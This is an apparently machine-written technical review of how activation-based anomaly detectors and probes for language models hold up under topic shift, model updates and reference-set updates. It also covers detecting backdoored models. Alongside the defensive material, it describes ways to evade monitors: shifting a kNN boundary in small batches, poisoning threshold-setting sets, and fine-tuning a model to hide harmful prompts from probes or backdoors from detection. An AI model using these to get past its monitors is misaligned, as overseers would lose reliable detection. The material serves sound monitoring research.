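The scores differ most in how easily the builder can repair them after a new topic appears. Adding 20 examples of the topic to the reference set lowers the kNN distance at its centre from 3.8 to about 0.24, and the detector then accepts nearly all later prompts on the topic. Adding fewer than ten would do nothing, because k is 10. The same 20 examples lower the single-mean Mahalanobis distance only from 6 to about 4.5. Bringing that distance under the threshold takes about 135 examples, which also increase the horizontal standard deviation from 1 to 2.2. An activation at (3, 0), in the gap between the two groups,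 then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.1 and passes, while kNN still flags it. A global score with a separate mean for each topic avoids this widening, provided the builder recognises the new prompts as a separate group.

### The surveillance-video audit

Rashidi (June 2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested both kinds of score with a reference set from a different place than the test footage. The audit used four collections of surveillance video: Ped1 and Ped2, which show pedestrian walkways, and Avenue and ShanghaiTech, which show university campuses. The anomalies include bicycles, carts and people running. Four pretrained image networks each turned every frame into a unit-length vector, and the detector compared that vector with those from a collection's normal training footage.

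The local score was one minus the average cosine similarity to the five nearest training frames. With this score, AUROC averaged 0.704 over all four collections when the reference came from the same collection and 0.499, about chance, when it came from another. Rashidi then repeated the test on three of the collections with a Mahalanobis distance, using a single mean and a shrunk covariance.

| Score | Same collection | Another collection | Worst pair |
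|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.707 | 0.505 | 0.374 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.704 | 0.497 | 0.354 |

A new threshold would not help here, because AUROC doesn't depend on one. A fall to chance means the detector no longer ranks anomalous frames above normal ones. One possible explanation is geometric. Suppose the change of scene moves a frame's vector by 10 units and an anomaly moves it by 1 more. If the second move is perpendicular to the first, the distance from the old scene rises only from 10 to 10.05. If the second move has a component of 0.5 units back towards the old scene, the distance falls to 9.54, and the anomalous frame gets a lower anomaly score than normal frames from the new scene. Something like this could produce the AUROCs below 0.5.

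When the reference set comes from the wrong scene, the two scores' averages differ by less than one point, so the audit gives no reason to prefer either. Rashidi attributes the failure to the features, which describe a particular scene. DINOv2, the strongest network in the original scenes, had the lowest average in new ones (0.490), though the four networks' averages there differed by only two points.

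However, the failure was not uniform. With DINOv2 and a reference set from ShanghaiTech, the AUROC on Ped2 was 0.714, higher than the 0.625 on Avenue with Avenue's own reference. At the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, even matched references produced about 26,400 false alarms per hour of 36,000 frames, compared with about 32,500 for mismatched ones.

The study has several limits. It has one author, tests one value of k, and compares the two scores on only three collections. Its confidence intervals treat neighbouring video frames as independent, so they are probably too narrow. Rashidi released the code, so the numbers are easy to check. A larger limit is that the data differ from those in activation monitoring. Each vector summarises a whole frame, in which an anomaly may occupy a few pixels, and a change of scene replaces the background completely. A language model's activations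 may shift less when the topic changes. The audit is good evidence that switching between local and global scores does not compensate for a badly mismatched reference set, but it can't be used to estimate the loss on text.

### Broader and separate reference sets

The simplest remedy is to collect normal inputs from more sources before deployment. Rashidi's results partly support this. ShanghaiTech, the only dataset with many scenes, was the best outside reference for Ped1 and Avenue, with average AUROCs of 0.560 and 0.539. For Ped2, it came second to Ped1, which shows a similar walkway. The gains are small, and none of these results comes close to the AUROC of a matched reference on Ped2.

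No collection of normal activations covers every case. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that a detector of machine-written text still did worse on an unfamiliar benchmark after training on several others combined. This is only an analogy for outlier scores, because that detector learned from labelled examples. Broadening the collection also makes some outliers harder to detect, because an activation that is normal in one setting becomes acceptable in all of them. For example, a request for patient records may be routine in a hospital's system but alarming in a shop's.

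The builder can avoid that problem by dividing normal inputs by a known context, such as customer, language or camera, and giving each context its own reference set and threshold. The gap between 0.70 and 0.50 in the audit shows how much a matching reference can matter. But if each context has its own covariance, ten contexts need ten times as much data. For activations with 4,096 entries, at ten activations per dimension, that comes to about 410,000 activations. A new context also starts with no reference set. The context label must come from a source that users can't control, or an attacker could choose the context in which an attack looks most ordinary.

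### Subtracting a background model

The relative Mahalanobis distance can cancel a shift in a direction unrelated to the classes, because the distances to the nearest class and to the background rise together. For the same reason, it misses anomalies in that direction.

The two distances no longer cancel if the shift lies along a direction that separates the classes, because the background has a larger variance there. Ren and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar inputs, not on normal inputs that change over time, so its value for handling shift is mostly theoretical. Rashidi suggested removing the background from the video frames themselves but did not test this.

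### Detecting a shift from a batch of inputs

Several hundred inputs can reveal a shift that is too small to notice in one. If anomaly scores are roughly Gaussian and their average rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the false-alarm rate only goes from 5% to about 9%. But the average of 400 scores has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the same rise is six standard errors. A two-sample test looks for such shifts by comparing a window of recent inputs with a sample of held-back normal ones.

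The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores. For every possible threshold, it takes the share of each set that falls below it, and uses the largest difference between the two shares. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole activations. Let κ(x, y) be a similarity that is 1 when x and y are equal and falls towards 0 with distance. Then

MMD² = average κ within the reference sample + average κ within the window − 2 × average κ between the two.

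The operator can find out how large MMD² can be by chance by mixing the two samples, splitting them at random many times and recomputing MMD² for each split. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on the representation. A test on a final layer may therefore detect a shift that a test on a middle layer misses. *Hopscotch* (2025) used MMD to measure how removing attention blocks changed Llama 3.1 8B. The discrepancy was 0.62 at layer 28 and 0.26 at layer 19. Rescaling the remaining blocks lowered these values to 0.40 and 0.11.

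*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies MMD to windows of user queries, represented as text embeddings. In a model extraction attack, someone sends many queries to copy a model, and each query may look plausible alone. Larger windows make detection easier but slower. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds this trade-off with image classifiers and includes the time to fill the window in the detection delay. At 10,000 inputs a day, a window of 400 takes about an hour to fill.

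Repeated testing requires a stricter alarm level, because a daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) simulates streams without any shift and chooses alarm levels that at most 5% of those streams exceed at any point. It computes a kNN distance on a language model's final-layer activations and combines several tests over time. One of them, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far recent values exceed their usual level, so a small but persistent rise eventually triggers an alarm.

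A statistically significant shift may still be harmless. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, compared probe scores for harmless prompts before and after updates to language models. The KS test flagged 97% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, but also 46% of the others. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor designed to flag only shifts that make a model's predictions worse. It samples alternative versions of the model's last layer and measures how strongly they disagree with the deployed one. This approach suits prediction errors, but it could miss an unusual internal process that still produces good predictions.

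### Reweighting the calibration inputs

If the mix of inputs has changed but every kind already appears in the calibration set, the operator can correct the p-values without collecting new normal examples. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the underlying method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès later extended it to outlier detection. Written for scores that rise with abnormality, the p-value that *ConfHit* gives for their method is

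p = [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration inputs that score at least as high as x] / [w(x) + sum of all w(xᵢ)].

The weight w(x) is the density of current normal inputs at x divided by the density of calibration inputs at x. When all weights equal 1, the weighted p-value is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration questions are easy and 200 are hard, but half of the questions the model now receives are hard. Each easy question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each hard one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Forty calibration questions, all hard, score higher than a new hard question. The new question's ordinary p-value is 41/1,001, or 0.041, so a 5% test flags it. Its weighted p-value is (2.5 + 40 × 2.5)/(2.5 + 1,000), or 0.102, so the same test doesn't flag it.

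The weights are usually unknown. In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) estimate them by training a classifier to tell recent inputs from calibration inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 75% chance of being recent, the odds are 3 to 1 and the weight is 3. They also limit the most extreme weights. In a simulated example, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) shows that weights estimated this way can bring the share of false discoveries back under control after a shift.

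The method works poorly when inputs that are now common were rare in the calibration set. If only 20 of the 1,000 calibration questions are hard and half of the current ones are, each hard question has a weight of 25. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), falls from 1,000 to about 78. A new hard question that scores above every calibration question still has a p-value of 25/1,025, or 0.024, so a test at the 1% level can never flag it.

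Randomisation removes this lower limit by drawing the p-value uniformly between 0 and 0.024, but a 1% test then detects the most extreme anomaly only about 41% of the time. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the weighted scores and read the p-value from its tail. They report that this detected anomalies where the standard method found none, and kept false discoveries under control in their tests. However, the guarantee then holds only approximately, given enough data.

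No weighting can handle a topic that is absent from the calibration set. *KMM-CP* (2026) formally requires that every input that can occur now was also possible under the calibration distribution. Recent traffic may also contain anomalies. If one type of anomaly has become common, the classifier learns that such inputs are typical of current traffic and gives them large weights, which raises their p-values and makes them harder to flag.

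### Extracting the reference set again after a model update

When the model changes, the builder can run the stored reference inputs through the new version to recompute the mean and covariance, or the stored neighbours, and then run the calibration inputs through it to set a new threshold. A builder who kept only the mean and covariance, and not the inputs, would have to collect a new reference set.

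The best evidence on which updates matter comes from linear probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models to detect content such as harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least five points in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, did so in 43%. Continued training can do more damage. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), it reduced probes to near chance within 1,500 steps.

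A threshold can also fail while AUROC stays almost constant. Shire and Kim set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later public version. After one Mistral 7B update, the probe flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts instead of 1.01%, yet its AUROC fell by less than 0.6 points. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. It doubled in two of the second nine, which mostly started from models that already had instruction tuning. In another of those nine, the false-alarm rate fell by about 95%, and the probe's detection rate dropped from 74% to 37%.

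Distance scores may be even more sensitive. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B and measured how far the average activation of harmless prompts moved at one layer, after dividing each entry by its standard deviation. The shifts had lengths of 16 to 59, almost entirely in directions that don't affect the probe's score, though every direction affects a Mahalanobis distance. If the 4,096 entries were independent, a shift of 16 would add 256 to the squared distance, and more than 80% of normal inputs would exceed a threshold set to flag 5% of them. Real entries are correlated, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that a distance detector can fail after an update that barely affects a probe.

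Resetting the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons. But it did not always restore detection. In the Mistral case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% at the new threshold. A quick check that needs no new labels is to count how many stored harmless prompts exceed the old threshold before and after an update. This check identified 94% of the damaged cases and cleared 89% of the rest, while a rule based on AUROC identified only 2%.

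Some researchers instead run the same prompts through both versions of the model and fit a linear map that translates the new activations back into the old space. This repaired all 111 of the damaged probes that Duan tried it on, judged by AUROC. But when Shire and Kim kept the old threshold after such a repair, one type of map left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. Mapping makes sense for a probe because it preserves the trained weights, but a kNN or Mahalanobis detector has none, so extracting the activations again is simpler.

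Another approach describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor inputs, which the builder can run through the new model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes built on such similarities. Probes whose anchors covered the whole dataset lost at most 0.4 points on average after quantisation. After fine-tuning on refusals, probes based on local anchors held up better than ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter model but worse on a 7-billion-parameter one.

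A detector that uses reference activations extracted after an update can miss a problem the update caused. If fine-tuning teaches the model to use Bob's rule everywhere, the new reference set contains activations produced by that rule, and the detector treats them as normal. The builder therefore has to check the model's behaviour on the reference inputs before trusting their activations.

### Activation-matched reference models

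A builder can train a second model to predict the normal activation for each prompt instead of storing normal activations. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations at every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. For a new prompt, the anomaly score is the distance between the two models' activations, summed over the layers.

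Comparing the suspect model's activations with those of a reference model could reduce false alarms on new topics. A kNN detector flags a harmless prompt about beekeeping if the reference set has nothing like it. The reference model also receives that prompt, and if its imitation of the suspect generalizes, the two models' activations will be close. They should differ mainly where the suspect does something it never did on the ordinary prompts.

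Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models on 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts, mostly to cover ordinary requests. One suspect had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the backdoor, but as a group they still scored 6 standard deviations above the ordinary groups. For all eight suspects with backdoors, prompts that contained the real trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above a set of ordinary prompts. The method was much weaker on political censorship. For DeepSeek-7B, prompts on sensitive topics scored only 0.85 standard deviations above normal.

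High scores for prompts related to a hidden trigger help an auditor guess the trigger, but they would be false alarms in a monitor. For one backdoor, prompts that resembled the trigger but didn't set it off scored 33 standard deviations above normal. The study ranks prompts for a human auditor and does not measure false alarms as incoming prompts change, so the advantage on new topics is plausible but unproven.

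The method also needs a clean model to start from. If the suspect model's unusual process also runs on ordinary prompts, the reference model learns to copy it and the difference disappears. Each audit requires a fine-tuning run, which the builder would have to repeat after every model update. Live monitoring would require running two models on every input.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, and argue that evasion ruins the backdoor. Their results are less clear-cut, because with one setting the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place among the 518. An attacker might accept the lower success rate to make the backdoor harder to detect.

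### Updating the stored neighbours

The remaining option is to update the reference set while the detector is in use. In a rolling update, the detector adds recent inputs that it accepted and drops the oldest ones. Rashidi suggests updating the video detector with a short sample from each new camera, though the audit did not test this.

Some methods also store likely anomalies. *OODD* (2025) keeps a queue of activations that look like outliers and scores each new input partly by its similarity to them, so it can recognise an anomaly that returns. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025) keeps one store of apparently normal inputs and one of apparent outliers, and fills both with the cases closest to the boundary between them. Those cases give the most information about where the boundary lies, but they are also the most likely to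 be in the wrong store. Entries learned from early outliers can also become less relevant when later outliers differ, so *TINS* (2026) replaces some of them over time.

### How updates absorb anomalies

Automatic updates that make a detector accept new kinds of normal activations can also make it accept anomalies. The cluster at (6, 0) in the first example could come from prompts in a new language or from prompts that trigger Bob's rule, and the activations and their distances would be the same in both cases. Adding twenty examples from the cluster makes kNN accept it immediately, whichever prompts produced it.

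Adding only accepted inputs to the reference set does not solve the problem. The detector flags every input from a new topic, so none are added, and an attacker can still move the boundary in small steps. With k = 10 and a kNN threshold of 0.6, ten inputs near the edge of the reference set, about 2.4 from the origin, would pass and join it. Ten more could then pass about 0.6 further out. After six such batches, or 60 inputs, the detector would accept an activation at (6, 0). With a single-mean Mahalanobis distance, the attacker would need well over a hundred inputs.

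Absorption can happen without an attacker. Shire and Kim tested a way of adjusting a threshold after a model update to keep the share of flagged traffic constant. It worked when harmful prompts made up 1% of traffic both before and after the update. But the adjustment treated a rise in harmful prompts as a change in what was normal, so the detection rate fell to between 20% and 32% when their share rose to 5%, and to below 7% when it rose to 25%.

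A few bad examples in a trusted set can do the same damage. When Shire and Kim placed ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000 used to set a new threshold, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% with a clean set. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 prompts falls near the tenth-highest score, so ten bad prompts can push it above the scores of all the harmless ones.

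Human review is the most direct safeguard. Reviewers can read every example in a newly formed cluster before it enters the reference set, which takes little time for a cluster of 20. Checking a random sample of all new inputs takes much more work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% are anomalous, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 and find no anomalies. Ten hidden anomalies make up 0.1% of a reference set of 10,000, and with k = 10 they can hide others. Review also works only for inputs whose answers people can check.

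Operators can slow absorption by holding new inputs in quarantine for a few weeks and by accepting fewer than k from any one account. But false alarms on a legitimate new topic continue during the quarantine, and a topic that only one customer uses may never become acceptable under the per-account limit. An attacker with many accounts can avoid that limit.

An operator can detect gradual changes by keeping a frozen copy of the original reference set alongside the updated one. The operator scores each input against both sets and reviews a sample of the inputs that pass only against the updated set. This doubles the computation needed for scoring, and the two results differ for more inputs as legitimate traffic moves away from the original set.

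The operator can also keep a private collection of known anomalies and check after every update that the detector still catches them. Shire and Kim tried this against an attacker who fine-tuned the model to hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe. The attack succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five attempts. Neither the AUROC rule nor a check on the false-alarm rate revealed it, but testing the probe on a collection of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category did. Shire and Kim designed the collection check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it, so it may work less well in practice. It also covers only anomalies the operator already knows about, and the operator has to keep those examples out of the reference set and away from anyone who can change the model.
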